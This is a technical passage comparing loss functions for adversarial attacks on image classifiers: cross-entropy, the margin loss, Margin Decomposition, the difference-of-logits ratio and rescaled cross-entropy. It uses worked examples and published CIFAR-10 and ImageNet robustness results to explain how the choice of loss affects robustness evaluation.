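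The margin lost by maximizing cross-entropy is also bounded. The sum in the formula is at least as large as its largest term and at most K − 1 times that term, so its logarithm lies between the margin and the margin plus log(K − 1). The image with the highest cross-entropy therefore has a margin at most log(K − 1) below the best one in the allowed set. This bound is about 2.2 for ten classes and 6.9 for 1,000. An attack that fully maximizes cross-entropy can miss an adversarial example only if the best margin is smaller than the bound. More images will meet this condition if the model's logits are small everywhere.

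### A counterexample with three classes

On the small classifier in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, which also appears in the paper by Robey and colleagues, a perfect cross-entropy attack misses an adversarial example. For an input (x_1, x_2), the three logits are

z_1 = −x_2, z_2 = −x_1, z_3 = x_1.

The attack starts at the point (0, −1), which has logits (1, 0, 0) and belongs to the first class. The attacker may shift the point by a Euclidean distance of up to 0.8. A shift of (a, b) changes the logits to (1 − b, −a, a).

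Moving up (positive b) lowers the true class's logit. Moving sideways raises one wrong class's logit and lowers the other's by the same amount. Of the two wrong classes, the margin loss includes only the one whose logit rises, so it increases as much from moving sideways as from moving up, and its best shift is diagonal, about (0.57, 0.57). Cross-entropy sums over both wrong classes, so the rise in one nearly cancels the fall in the other, and its best shift uses the whole budget to move up.

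| Shift | Logits | Cross-entropy | Margin | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 0) | 0.55 | −1 | Correct |
| (0, 0.8) | (0.2, 0, 0) | 0.97 | −0.2 | Correct |
| (0.57, 0.57) | (0.43, −0.57, 0.57) | 0.92 | 0.13 | Wrong |

Robey and colleagues find the cross-entropy maximum from a plot, and a short calculation confirms it. For a fixed sideways shift a, the best b is √(0.64 − a²), so the attacker maximizes log(exp(a) + exp(−a)) + √(0.64 − a²). Compared with a = 0, a sideways shift raises the first term by at most a²/2 and lowers the second by at least a²/1.6, which is more, so any such shift lowers the loss.

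The same calculation works for any budget up to 1. An adversarial example exists once the budget exceeds 1/√2, about 0.71, so a perfect cross-entropy attack fails to find one for every budget between 0.71 and 1. Above 1, moving straight up causes an error and pushes cross-entropy past log 3, the level above which the prediction is guaranteed to be wrong.

The result depends on the Euclidean budget, where moving sideways leaves less room for moving up. If each coordinate had its own budget, as with the L-infinity limit common in image attacks, both losses would be maximized at the same corners of the square. More steps, more restarts or higher precision would not help, because the failure doesn't come from a weak optimizer or rounding.

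### Why training can use a bound that an attack cannot

Cross-entropy divided by log 2 is an upper bound on the 0-1 classification error, which makes cross-entropy suitable for training. If this bound averages 0.05 over a set of images, the model misclassifies at most 5 percent of them.

Raising the bound gives no similar guarantee. In the counterexample, the shift (0, 0.8) raises the scaled cross-entropy from 0.80 to 1.40. The error is then at most 1.40, but this is true of every prediction because the error is always 0 or 1. An attacker needs a quantity that guarantees an error when it is high enough. The margin guarantees one as soon as it exceeds zero, while cross-entropy does so only above log K.

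Robey and colleagues conclude that attacker and defender should use different losses in adversarial training. Their method finds a perturbation by maximizing the margin with BETA, then updates the weights to lower the cross-entropy on the perturbed image. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 this way and compared it with ordinary adversarial training, in which attacker and defender both use cross-entropy. Both methods took ten attack steps per update. The table gives each network's lowest robust accuracy across five attacks.

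| Loss the attack maximizes in training | Unmodified images, best checkpoint | Robust accuracy, best checkpoint | Robust accuracy, end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 83.71 | 43.64 | 39.45 |
| Margin, one run per wrong class | 85.37 | 44.32 | 44.12 |

At the best checkpoint the two networks are almost equally robust, but by the end of training the ordinary network has lost more than four points and the BETA-trained network almost nothing. Robey and colleagues attribute the ordinary network's decline, which researchers call robust overfitting, to the mismatch between cross-entropy and the error. The difference could also come from BETA's more thorough search, which targets all nine wrong classes of every image instead of running one untargeted attack. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the search from that of the loss. The search also makes training considerably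 slower.

### Shifting and rescaling the logits

A constant added to every logit cancels out in the margin, which is a difference of two logits. A positive constant s that multiplies every logit does not cancel:

s·z_r − s·z_y = s(z_r − z_y).

This rescaling doesn't change which images PGD visits from a given starting point, apart from rounding error. It multiplies the gradient by the positive factor s, which leaves the gradient's signs unchanged, and it preserves the order of the logits, so the runner-up class stays the same. A Euclidean attack that divides the gradient by its length before each step also follows the same path. APGD's step-size rule is unaffected because it depends on whether the loss increased, not on how much. With cross-entropy, rescaling the logits can change the attack's path even in exact arithmetic.

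Rescaling the logits does matter when a result depends on the size of the loss. With a confidence margin κ of 5, an attack must produce a clear mistake on a model whose logit gaps are around 4, but only a slight one on a model whose gaps are around 40. In Carlini and Wagner's original attack, multiplying the logits by 10 has the same effect as multiplying the loss weight c by 10, so c has to be searched for again. Average margins on two models with different logit scales don't show which model is closer to making mistakes.

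The argument also assumes that s is the same for every image. In a real network, the overall size of the logits can change from one image to the next, including between steps of the same attack. If s depends on the image and m is the margin before scaling, the gradient of s·m is

s∇m + m∇s.

Until the attack succeeds, m is negative, so the second term favors steps that make s smaller. For example, a step that shrinks all four logits by 10 percent, from (10, 6, 4, 2) to (9, 5.4, 3.6, 1.8), raises the margin loss from −4 to −3.6. But the runner-up's logit is still 60 percent of the true class's, and continuing to shrink all the logits by the same factor will never change the prediction.

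## When does the margin loss point the wrong way?

The margin loss gives the runner-up's logit and the true class's logit equal and opposite weights, but one logit can be more sensitive to changes in the image than the other. If the true class's logit is much more sensitive, the gradient ∇z_r − ∇z_y is almost the same as −∇z_y. The attack then lowers the true class's logit, and the runner-up's logit has little effect on the attack's direction. *Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) named this problem and introduced an attack to get around it.

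### A trap in one dimension

Their example is a classifier with a single input x and two logits. The unmodified input is x = 0, the first class is correct, and the attacker may move x anywhere between −2 and 2. The numbers below are made up to show the same behavior, and the logits vary linearly between rows.

| x | z_1 (true class) | z_2 | Margin z_2 − z_1 | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 4 | 4.5 | 0.5 | Wrong |
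| −1 | 4 | 1.5 | −2.5 | Correct |
| 0 | 3 | 1 | −2 | Correct |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | Correct |

Moving right from 0 lowers z_1 at rate 1 and z_2 at rate 0.5, so the margin rises and the attack moves right. It stops at x = 2, where the prediction is still correct. The only misclassified points are near x = −2. An attack that maximized z_2 alone would have found them, because z_2 keeps rising as x moves left.

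The margin loss points the wrong way here because the logits bend. If both were straight lines, the margin would be one too, and its slope would point to the better end of the range even if the two logits changed at very different rates. Random starts help, because the margin rises to the left from any start below −1. One start in four succeeds, and at least one of ten succeeds 94 percent of the time. For an image with thousands of pixel values, the share of good starting points could be far smaller.

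### Measuring the imbalance

Ma and colleagues compare the two parts of the margin's gradient, ∇z_r and −∇z_y, pixel by pixel. They keep only the pixels where the parts have opposite signs. At each of these, the larger part decides which way the pixel moves. They add up the size of the margin's gradient over the pixels that the runner-up's part decides, which gives r_1, and over the pixels that the true class's part decides, which gives r_2. The gradient imbalance ratio is

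GIR = max( r_1 / r_2, r_2 / r_1 ).

Suppose the two parts, runner-up first, are (0.5, −0.2), (−0.1, 0.7), (−0.3, 0.6) and (0.4, 0.3) at four pixels. The fourth pixel doesn't count because its parts have the same sign. The runner-up's part is larger in magnitude at the first pixel, so r_1 is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. The true class's part is larger at the second and third, so r_2 is 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9, and the ratio r_2/r_1 is 3. Multiplying all logits by a constant scales both sums equally, so the ratio doesn't change.

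On 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the ratio was much higher for some published defenses than for an undefended network or one with standard adversarial training. But the ratio is a poor guide to how wrong an evaluation is. A defense called MART has a higher ratio than one called sensible adversarial training. Yet for MART, the attack described below gives a robust accuracy only 4 points lower than PGD on cross-entropy does, compared with 21 points lower for sensible adversarial training. The ratio measures the gradient at one point, and it can change within a few steps.

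Running PGD on one term of the margin loss at a time is a more direct test. Ma and colleagues did this on the full CIFAR-10 test set, using 20 steps of size 2/255. Against the network with standard adversarial training, either term alone gave a weaker attack than the full margin. Against four other defenses, maximizing only the runner-up's logit gave a stronger attack than the full margin.

Three of those four defenses train with label smoothing, which teaches the network to spread part of its probability evenly over the classes instead of giving it all to the true class. This pushes the wrong classes' logits towards a common value and probably flattens their gradients, so the true class's logit dominates the gradient of the margin loss. To test this, Ma and colleagues added label smoothing to standard adversarial training. Robust accuracy under PGD rose from 45.32 to 51.15 percent, but under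 their own attack it fell slightly, from 44.70 to 44.54 percent, so PGD alone would have misleadingly shown a gain of almost 6 points.

### The Margin Decomposition attack

Their attack, Margin Decomposition (MD), gives each term some time on its own before combining them. With 100 steps, one run goes as follows.

1. Start from a random point in the allowed set.
2. For the first 20 steps, maximize a single term. This is z_r on one restart and −z_y on the next, in alternation.
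3. For the other 80 steps, maximize the full margin z_r − z_y.
4. Keep the image with the highest loss so far, and restart.

In each stage the step size starts at 2ε and shrinks to zero along a cosine curve. A step of 2ε is enough to cross a pixel's whole allowed range, so in the published algorithm the first step of the second stage moves every pixel with a nonzero gradient to one edge of its range, wherever the first stage left it. The point the first stage reached affects the second stage only through the signs of the margin's gradient there.

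Ma and colleagues ran the attack with a perturbation budget of 8/255 on 17 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks. They also built an ensemble by replacing two of AutoAttack's four attacks with two versions of MD, one untargeted and one that runs once for each wrong class. The table gives robust accuracy in percent for eight of the networks.

| Defense | PGD, cross-entropy | PGD, margin | MD | AutoAttack | MD ensemble |
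|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial interpolation | 73.05 | 73.12 | 45.07 | 36.46 | 36.55 |
| Feature scattering | 69.35 | 69.56 | 42.16 | 36.65 | 36.25 |
| Bilateral training | 61.20 | 61.50 | 39.39 | 36.61 | 36.48 |
| Sensible training | 60.61 | 60.68 | 39.91 | 34.19 | 33.84 |
| Max-margin training | 47.96 | 48.10 | 43.82 | 41.51 | 41.34 |
| JARN-AT1 | 19.36 | 50.15 | 17.32 | 16.55 | 16.51 |
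| TRADES | 54.98 | 55.07 | 52.74 | 52.54 | 52.51 |
| Standard adversarial training | 45.32 | 51.49 | 44.70 | 44.45 | 44.45 |

On the first four networks, both PGD attacks overstate robustness by 21 to 28 points compared with MD. AutoAttack had already exposed the weakness of these defenses, and its robustness estimates are 3 to 9 points lower than those of MD alone. The MD ensemble improves on AutoAttack for 13 of the 17 networks, but never by more than 0.40 points, and it is slightly worse on two. So the discovery matters most to someone who evaluates with a single attack that takes little compute.

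The margin column needs some caution. It puts the margin loss 6 points behind cross-entropy on standard adversarial training, but *Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) found the margin loss 1 to 3 points ahead on each of four datasets. Ma and colleagues gave PGD on cross-entropy five restarts but don't say how many they gave the margin attack, so a difference in restarts may account for some of the gap.

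### Restarts, step sizes and targets

Some of MD's gain over ordinary PGD could come from its step-size schedule rather than its loss. PGD used a fixed step of 0.8/255, a twentieth of MD's first step.

Too few restarts explain little of PGD's weakness. Ma and colleagues ran PGD with 400 steps and 100 restarts on 1,000 images, and it still left 70.70 percent robust accuracy on the adversarial interpolation network and 64.10 percent on feature scattering. Momentum, which carries part of each step into the next, made the attack weaker on three of the four networks they tried.

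Larger initial steps, over a range from 2/255 to 20/255, made MD a clearly stronger attack. The paper doesn't report a run of the full margin loss on its own with the same large, shrinking steps, which would have separated the effect of the schedule from that of the loss. The other ablations, all on the adversarial interpolation network, don't separate the two either, because all three versions of the attack use both the single terms and the large steps. Dropping the second stage raised robust accuracy from 45.07 to 45.72 percent, and swapping the stages raised it to 47.08. All three figures are at least 26 points below PGD's.

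Output Diversified Initialization (ODI) follows a random combination of the logits for its first two steps and then maximizes the margin. In this comparison, it used the same 0.8/255 step and five restarts as PGD on cross-entropy, yet it reduced the adversarial interpolation network's accuracy to 50.85 percent. A better starting direction therefore accounted for about 22 points of MD's 28-point advantage over PGD, without large steps throughout or splitting the margin.

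An experiment without exact gradients also suggests that the loss is an explanation. SPSA estimates a gradient by querying the model at many randomly perturbed images. Ma and colleagues changed only its loss, to MD's two-stage version. The success rate on 1,000 images rose from 24.8 to 40.3 percent for adversarial interpolation, from 28.2 to 45.6 percent for feature scattering, and from 37.9 to 48.8 percent for sensible training.

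Choosing targets has limited benefit when the rest of the attack stays the same. PGD with a separate margin run for each wrong class still left 66.30 percent accuracy on the adversarial interpolation network, while Auto-PGD with a targeted, rescaled margin left 37.53 percent and targeted MD left 37.54 percent. Splitting the margin adds little once an attack takes large early steps and tries every class. Targeted MD gained 1.52 points over targeted Auto-PGD on bilateral training, 1.07 on sensible training and less than 0.6 on every other network.

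*Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) re-tested MD on 29 newer networks for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The re-test isn't independent, since Huang and Ma co-wrote both papers. With 100 steps, MD left every network with 0.7 to 2.0 points less robust accuracy than PGD on the margin loss did. It came within 0.7 points of AutoAttack, which takes 4,900 steps. Using Auto-PGD's adaptive step size with the margin loss usually changed the result by less than 0.2 points, so a better step-size schedule alone doesn't explain MD's lead on these networks.

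The same tests give less support to alternating between the terms. Xie and colleagues ran MD with one restart, so each run used only one of the terms. Their Probability Margin Attack, which applies the same two-stage scheme to probabilities, grew weaker when they divided the same 100 steps among two or five restarts. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) introduced an attack that alternates between complete losses. It matched MD closely on most networks and beat it on several ImageNet networks. Changing the loss partway through a run may therefore matter more than how MD divides the margin.

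### Only two logits count

The margin loss also ignores every wrong class except the current runner-up. Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, show the cost with a three-class model whose logits are all straight lines in one input. To put numbers on it, let x run from −1 to 1, and suppose the two wrong classes' margins over the true class are

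−1 + 0.8x and −1 − 1.5x.

When PGD starts to the right of 0, the first wrong class is the runner-up, and PGD moves to x = 1, where the margin is −0.2 and the prediction is still correct. When it starts to the left, the second wrong class is the runner-up, and PGD reaches a margin of 0.5, which is an error. A random start succeeds half the time, so at least one of two starts succeeds with probability 75 percent. Both wrong-class logits are linear in x, and PGD gets stuck because the margin loss uses the larger of the two.

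Gowal and colleagues then drew a million random linear models of this kind. With two restarts, PGD on the margin loss found an error in 96.16 percent of the cases where one existed. When the attacker could reach only one of the two wrong classes, the figure was 92.39 percent. On four adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, extra restarts of ordinary PGD eventually stopped helping, while targeting different classes continued to find errors. On an MNIST network with less linear logits, extra restarts were slightly more useful than targeting different classes.

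Gao and colleagues measured the effect with 20-step PGD. Running the attack once for each wrong class raised the success rate over the ordinary margin loss by 2.23 points on CIFAR-10, 1.97 on CIFAR-100, 2.48 on SVHN and 1.78 on Tiny-ImageNet. These runs also take many times as many gradient steps, so the gain isn't due to the choice of class alone.

### Does the attack oscillate between targets?

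When the runner-up changes from wrong class r to wrong class s, the gradient jumps from ∇z_r − ∇z_y to ∇z_s − ∇z_y. This may reverse the update direction at some pixels. An attack that kept switching between r and s could waste its steps.

The attack can switch back and forth between classes only if the logits are curved or some pixels have reached the edge of their range. In a locally linear model with no pixels at their limits, each step that follows class r raises r's margin as much as a step of that size can. Class s can overtake r only if its margin rises faster still. The attack then follows s and raises its margin faster than r's could ever rise, so r never leads again.

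*Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method* (Yamamura, Sato et al., 2022) introduces ACG, an attack that mixes each new gradient with the previous search direction, and tracks which class the margin loss targets during the attack. With both attacks maximizing the margin loss, ACG found more adversarial examples than Auto-PGD on 63 of 64 robust models. It also changed its target class more often than Auto-PGD. This suggests that frequent switching doesn't usually ruin an attack, though it doesn't prove that switching helps, because ACG also moves farther at each step.

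Tariolle and Yger (2026), in *Opportunistic Target Selection*, tried fixing the target early and keeping it. They used Square Attack, which changes random square patches and needs no gradients, on an ImageNet ResNet-50. With cross-entropy, fixing the target raised the success rate from 85.0 to 98.0 percent. With the margin loss, the success rate stayed at 98.7 percent and the average number of iterations rose from 1,453 to 1,583. This suggests that changes of runner-up did little harm to the margin-loss attack in this setting. However, Square Attack keeps a patch only if it improves the loss, so a jump in the gradient can't misdirect it. Testing whether oscillation harms PGD would require running PGD with and without fixing the runner-up after a few steps, using the same total number of steps for both.

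## How does the difference-of-logits-ratio loss remove the dependence on scale?

The margin loss can rise when all the logits shrink together, although the prediction is no closer to changing. Croce and Hein proposed a loss on which such changes have no effect. Their difference-of-logits ratio (DLR) divides the margin by a second difference of logits, so that any factor common to all the logits cancels. For an image with true class y, it is

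DLR = −(z_y − z_r) / (z_(1) − z_(3)),

where z_r is the highest wrong-class logit, and z_(1) and z_(3) are the largest and third-largest of all the logits, whichever classes they belong to. In the running example, with logits (10, 6, 4, 2) and the first class true, the numerator is 10 − 6 = 4 and the denominator is 10 − 4 = 6, so the loss is −0.67.

### Shifts and factors cancel

Suppose a model multiplies every logit by a positive number s and then adds a constant b. Neither change affects the order of the logits, so the same classes fill the same places in the formula. The constant b cancels inside each difference, which leaves

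−s(z_y − z_r) / ( s(z_(1) − z_(3)) ),

and s cancels between the numerator and the denominator. The table compares the three losses on the running example.

| Change to the logits | Cross-entropy | Margin loss | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.021 | −4 | −0.67 |
| Add 100 | 0.021 | −4 | −0.67 |
| Divide by 10 | 0.98 | −0.4 | −0.67 |
| Multiply by 10 | 4.2 × 10⁻¹⁸ | −40 | −0.67 |

The proof holds even if s and b vary between images. If one network's logits at each image x are s(x) times another's, both networks have the same DLR everywhere, and therefore the same DLR gradient. So a step that shrinks all the logits by 10 percent leaves DLR unchanged, although it raises the margin loss.

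When the scale s is constant, PGD gains little from switching from the margin loss to DLR, because PGD with the margin loss already visits the same images at any constant scale, apart from rounding. Croce and Hein point out that an extreme rescaling could in principle mask the margin loss's gradient too, but in 32-bit arithmetic the logits would have to shrink by more than thirty orders of magnitude.

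A constant factor in the loss matters more to attacks that weigh the loss against the size of the change, as Carlini and Wagner's original attack does. *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (2020) treats misclassification as a constraint, using DLR with its sign reversed. The reversed loss stays between 0 and 1 until the attack succeeds, so the weight on the constraint should not need to change with a model's logit scale. Croce and Hein prove that FAB, which doesn't use a ratio, also returns the same image after any shift or rescaling of the logits.

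The term "scale-invariant attack" can also refer to attacks that combine gradients from copies of an image with scaled-down pixel values, so that the resulting image is more likely to fool other models.

### Why the denominator uses the third-largest logit

On a correctly classified image, the true class has the largest logit, so the denominator is z_y − z_3, where z_3 is the third-largest logit. Since z_3 is at most z_r, the denominator is at least as large as the numerator, and DLR lies between −1 and 0.

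We can read the loss as a position. On a line from z_3 up to z_y, the runner-up's logit lies a fraction

t = (z_r − z_3) / (z_y − z_3)

of the way along, and DLR equals t − 1. In the running example, the runner-up's 6 is a third of the way from 4 to 10. The loss is −1 when the runner-up ties with the third class, and it reaches 0 when the runner-up draws level with the true class.

If the denominator used the second-largest logit instead of the third-largest, the ratio would be −(z_y − z_r)/(z_y − z_r), which is −1 on every correctly classified image. Its gradient would be zero, so PGD would not change the image. Two logits are not enough because a loss that ignores shifts and rescaling can depend only on which of the two is larger.

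When the top three logits are shifted or rescaled, the position t is the only independent quantity that stays the same, so any loss that uses only these logits and has both invariances must be a function of t. If the loss rises smoothly with t, its gradient has the same direction as DLR's, and PGD takes the same steps. Among these losses, the exact formula matters only for rules that use the size of the loss.

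Using a logit further down the ranking in the denominator would also make the ratio scale-invariant. Croce and Hein say they chose the third-largest because DLR is then high where the true class and the runner-up nearly tie and the third class is lower, which favors a change of prediction. Their targeted version uses the average of the third- and fourth-largest logits in the denominator, again to stop the loss from being constant.

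DLR becomes positive once the attack succeeds, because a wrong class then has the largest logit. Le and colleagues prove that the sign of DLR, like that of the margin loss, separates correct predictions from errors. An adversarial example therefore exists if the maximum of DLR over the allowed set is positive. In one of their examples, the runner-up is one unit above the third class and the logit gap is g, so DLR is −g/(1 + g), which rises to 0 as the gap closes.

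### How the gradient divides its push

To find the attack's direction, we differentiate DLR with respect to each logit. On a correctly classified image, with D = z_y − z_3, the weights are

- −(z_r − z_3)/D² on the true class,
- 1/D on the runner-up,
- −(z_y − z_r)/D² on the third class,

and zero on every other class. In the running example, they are −2/36 = −0.06, 1/6 = 0.17 and −4/36 = −0.11. Multiplying the logits by 10 divides all three weights by 10. Their signs and proportions stay the same, so PGD's step does too.

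The next table compares these weights with those of the other losses. Each row is scaled so that the positive weights sum to one, up to rounding.

| Loss | True class | Runner-up | Third class | Fourth class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | −1 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Margin loss | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| DLR | −0.33 | 1 | −0.67 | 0 |

Cross-entropy raises the third class's logit, while DLR lowers it. Two thirds of DLR's downward push goes to a class that the model isn't predicting. The gradient formula that Xie and colleagues write out shows the reason once we regroup its terms:

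∇DLR = [ t(∇z_r − ∇z_y) + (1 − t)(∇z_r − ∇z_3) ] / D.

The first difference is the gradient of the margin loss. Following the second raises the runner-up's logit relative to the third class's, which doesn't by itself bring the image closer to being misclassified. Early in an attack on a confidently classified image, t, the weight on the first difference, is often small, so the second difference gets most of the weight. As the runner-up's logit approaches the true class's, t tends to one and the direction of DLR's gradient becomes that of the margin loss.

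DLR can therefore increase while the attack moves away from success. Suppose that brightening a pixel lowers the true class's logit at rate 1, lowers the runner-up's at rate 0.5 and leaves the others unchanged. The margin loss's gradient entry for that pixel is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so an attack that maximizes the margin loss brightens the pixel and narrows the gap between the two logits. DLR's entry is 0.056 − 0.083 = −0.03, so an attack that maximizes DLR darkens it. Darkening by one unit gives the logits (11, 6.5, 4, 2). The gap widens from 4 to 4.5, yet DLR rises from −0.67 to −0.64 because its denominator grows by a larger factor than the gap.

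When the second- and third-largest logits are tied, the gradient of the DLR loss with respect to the true-class logit is zero. With the logits (10, 6, 6, 2), where the true class has logit 10, the gradient weights are 0 on the true class, +0.25 on one of the tied classes and −0.25 on the other. The next step usually breaks the tie. But if two of a model's output units always agree, DLR could stay at −1 over a whole region, and the attack would have no gradient there, while the margin loss would work normally.

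DLR also multiplies the true class's contribution by t. When the wrong classes have similar logits, this smaller weight can partly correct the imbalance that Ma and colleagues found in the margin loss's gradient.

### Where the ratio breaks down

DLR's denominator uses the third-largest logit, so the loss needs at least three classes. It can't be used on a two-class model, such as a ballot reader that only decides whether a bubble is filled or empty. *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026) uses a "modified DLR" without the denominator, which is the margin loss. The paper switched from cross-entropy because Auto-PGD with cross-entropy could not reduce one network's accuracy to zero, even with a budget that let every pixel take any value.

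The ratio is also unstable when the three largest logits nearly coincide. With the logits (5, 4.999, 4.998, 0), DLR is −0.5. Raising the third logit by 0.001 makes the loss −1, and lowering it by 0.008 makes the loss −0.1. Changes this small can come from rounding in 16-bit arithmetic, and they change the gradient's direction as well as its length. If all three logits are equal, the formula divides zero by zero. Adding a tiny constant to the denominator avoids this, but DLR is then no longer exactly scale-invariant.

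DLR is less useful once an image is misclassified. If the true class has the third-largest logit, the numerator and denominator are the same difference, so the loss is exactly 1 and its gradient is zero. For example, if the logits are (4, 10, 6, 2) and the true class is the first, PGD can't use the DLR gradient to lower the true class's logit further. This doesn't matter when the attack only needs to cause a misclassification.

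Randomized defenses add a random component to the classifier, so its prediction can vary from run to run and one misclassification does not guarantee another. Croce and Hein tested nine combinations of such a defense and a budget, and in all nine Auto-PGD left robust accuracy lower with cross-entropy than with DLR, by 0.6 to 5.4 points. They note that cross-entropy keeps lowering the model's confidence in the correct class, which helps when predictions vary.

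### A comparison on 43 models

Croce and Hein compared the three losses on 43 deterministic models trained to resist L-infinity attacks, 31 of them for CIFAR-10, nine for MNIST, two for CIFAR-100 and one for ImageNet. For each loss they ran Auto-PGD, as well as PGD with and without momentum at three step sizes (ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε, where ε is the perturbation budget). Every attack used 100 steps and five restarts. The table gives the average robust accuracy for Auto-PGD and for the version of PGD that most often did best, which used momentum and a step of ε/4.

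| Loss | PGD with momentum | Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84 | 54.00 |
| Margin loss | 50.42 | 49.46 |
| DLR | 50.47 | 48.53 |

Auto-PGD beat the best of the six PGD versions on 32 models with cross-entropy, 37 with the margin loss and 35 with DLR, so its advantage isn't limited to one loss.

In the results for PGD with momentum, the margin loss was stronger than DLR on 37 of the 43 models, by about one point on average. They tied on one model, and DLR was stronger on the other five, by up to 17 points, which made the two averages almost equal. Cross-entropy was also stronger than DLR on 25 of the 43 models. Its average is worse mainly because it failed badly on a few networks. One of them, the ResNet-110 that Pang and colleagues trained without adversarial training, accounts for about 2 of the 4.4 points between the cross-entropy and DLR averages.

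Of the five networks on which DLR did better, two came from bilateral training and one each from feature scattering, adversarial interpolation and sensible training. These are the four methods on which the Margin Decomposition attack had its largest advantage over PGD. This pattern suggests DLR helps by reducing the true class's weight in the gradient. Removing the scale from the logits may also help, but the comparison cannot separate the two effects.

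Croce and Hein also compared the best result for each loss on each model. The margin loss was up to 21 points worse than DLR and never more than 5 points better. The 21-point gap occurred on one of the bilateral training networks, where robust accuracy was 56.71 percent under the margin loss and 35.15 percent under DLR. Both results used PGD without momentum and a large step size of 2ε, which did worse than smaller step sizes on most other models. Croce and Hein suggest that these defenses distort the loss so much that the large steps work as a kind of informed random search.

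The 5-point limit applies when the evaluator has tried several attacks and kept the best. On Atzmon and colleagues' network, PGD with momentum and a step of ε/4 left robust accuracy at 40.21 percent with the margin loss and 50.03 percent with DLR. Without momentum and with the smallest step, it was 40.37 percent with the margin loss and 57.45 percent with DLR. An evaluator who used DLR with one badly chosen step size could have overstated this network's robustness by 17 points.

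The evidence suggests that the two losses are about equally strong on average, and that DLR fails less severely when the attack also chooses its step size well. DLR's reliability was one of Croce and Hein's arguments for including it in AutoAttack. On every one of their 49 deterministic models, Auto-PGD with targeted DLR was within 12 points of the best of the four attacks, whereas Auto-PGD with cross-entropy was up to 89 points behind. Not all of this difference is due to the loss, because the DLR attack ran once for each of nine target classes and the cross-entropy attack ran only once.

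When Croce and Hein tested six models under a Euclidean budget, no two losses differed by more than 0.8 points under Auto-PGD on any model. None of the six showed the severe failures that separated the losses in the larger comparison, so the small differences may reflect the choice of models more than the type of budget.

### Results on newer models

On today's strongest models, DLR is usually slightly weaker than the margin loss. Xie and colleagues attacked 29 highly ranked models from RobustBench with 100 steps of PGD, and DLR was weaker on 28 of them. The differences between the two losses were mostly below 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and between 0.4 and 1.3 points on ImageNet. The one exception may be a misprint, because the margin loss's figure for that model is a full point higher with PGD than with Auto-PGD, while on other CIFAR-10 models the two attacks agree within 0.3 points.

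DLR was stronger than cross-entropy on all 18 CIFAR models but weaker on 8 of the 11 ImageNet models. With 1,000 classes, many wrong classes can have similar logits, and lowering the third-largest logit may only move another class into third place. Xie and colleagues' loss, the difference between two softmax probabilities, beat DLR on all 29 models, by about two points on ImageNet.

These results are consistent with the earlier ones. RobustBench ranks models with AutoAttack, which includes a DLR attack. A defense that DLR breaks easily would not reach the top of the leaderboard, so a sample from the top leaves out the models on which DLR was most useful. On the remaining models, the margin loss has a small lead, as it did on most of the models Croce and Hein tested.

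Gao and colleagues tested the rescaling more directly by comparing seven ways of rescaling the logits inside the loss, using a targeted attack on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The attack fooled the model on the most images without rescaling, and they name targeted DLR as one of the rescalings that made the attack less reliable. But different rescalings succeeded on partly different images, so an evaluator with spare computing time could fool the model on more images by running several.

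Yu also objects that DLR, like the margin loss, leaves out some of the logits. On ImageNet, DLR's gradient at any step uses three of the 1,000.

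## Can cross-entropy be repaired by rescaling the logits?

The margin loss and DLR avoid saturation by leaving most of the logits out. The alternative is to keep cross-entropy, which has a term for every class, and change the size of the logits before the softmax. No single constant suits every model. Multiplying them by 10 helped against the reweighted defense described earlier but, as *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* also reports, weakened the attack on a network with ordinary adversarial training. Several attacks therefore compute the factor from the model's own outputs, for each image and at each step. In its general form, the loss is

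L = CE(c · z), with c = T / (a measure of how large the logits are),

where T is a fixed number. If a model multiplies all its logits by 10, the measure grows tenfold, c shrinks tenfold, and the softmax receives the same numbers as before.

An early version of this repair used one scaling factor for each network. *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks* (2020) studies networks whose weights take only a few values and whose gradients often vanish. A very small factor makes the probabilities nearly equal, which produces a strong error signal at the loss, but it also shrinks that signal as it passes back through the network. The paper concludes that a good factor has to balance these two effects.

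### Dividing by the largest logit

Schwinn, Raab and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks*, studied 19 CIFAR-10 networks trained to resist attacks. On four, PGD with cross-entropy overstated robustness by more than 7 points. Two of these were unusually confident, and the other two had logits so close to zero that their highest probability stayed below 0.51.

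The Jitter loss divides the logits by the largest absolute logit and multiplies them by 10. In the running example the largest logit is 10, so the logits stay at (10, 6, 4, 2). The rescaled logits always lie between −10 and 10, so no two can differ by more than 20. However, adding the same constant to every logit can change the loss. In the example, adding 100 leaves the prediction and ordinary cross-entropy unchanged, but lowers Jitter's probability for the true class from 0.979 to 0.36.

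Jitter also replaces cross-entropy with the Euclidean distance between the softmax probabilities and a vector with a one for the true class and zeros elsewhere. It adds random noise to the probabilities before measuring the distance. Schwinn and colleagues tuned the noise's standard deviation for each network on 100 images, trying values up to 0.2. The runner-up's probability in the running example is only 0.018, so noise of that size can largely determine which wrong classes a step favors, and the attack then reaches more of them. This noise doesn't help cross-entropy, which depends only on the true class's probability.

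Jin and Rinard's network is one of the two with tiny logits. The table gives its robust accuracy under 100 steps of Auto-PGD, which shows what each part contributes.

| Loss | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 52.34 |
| Cross-entropy on rescaled logits | 18.29 |
| Euclidean distance on rescaled logits | 18.13 |
| The same with noise (Jitter) | 7.54 |

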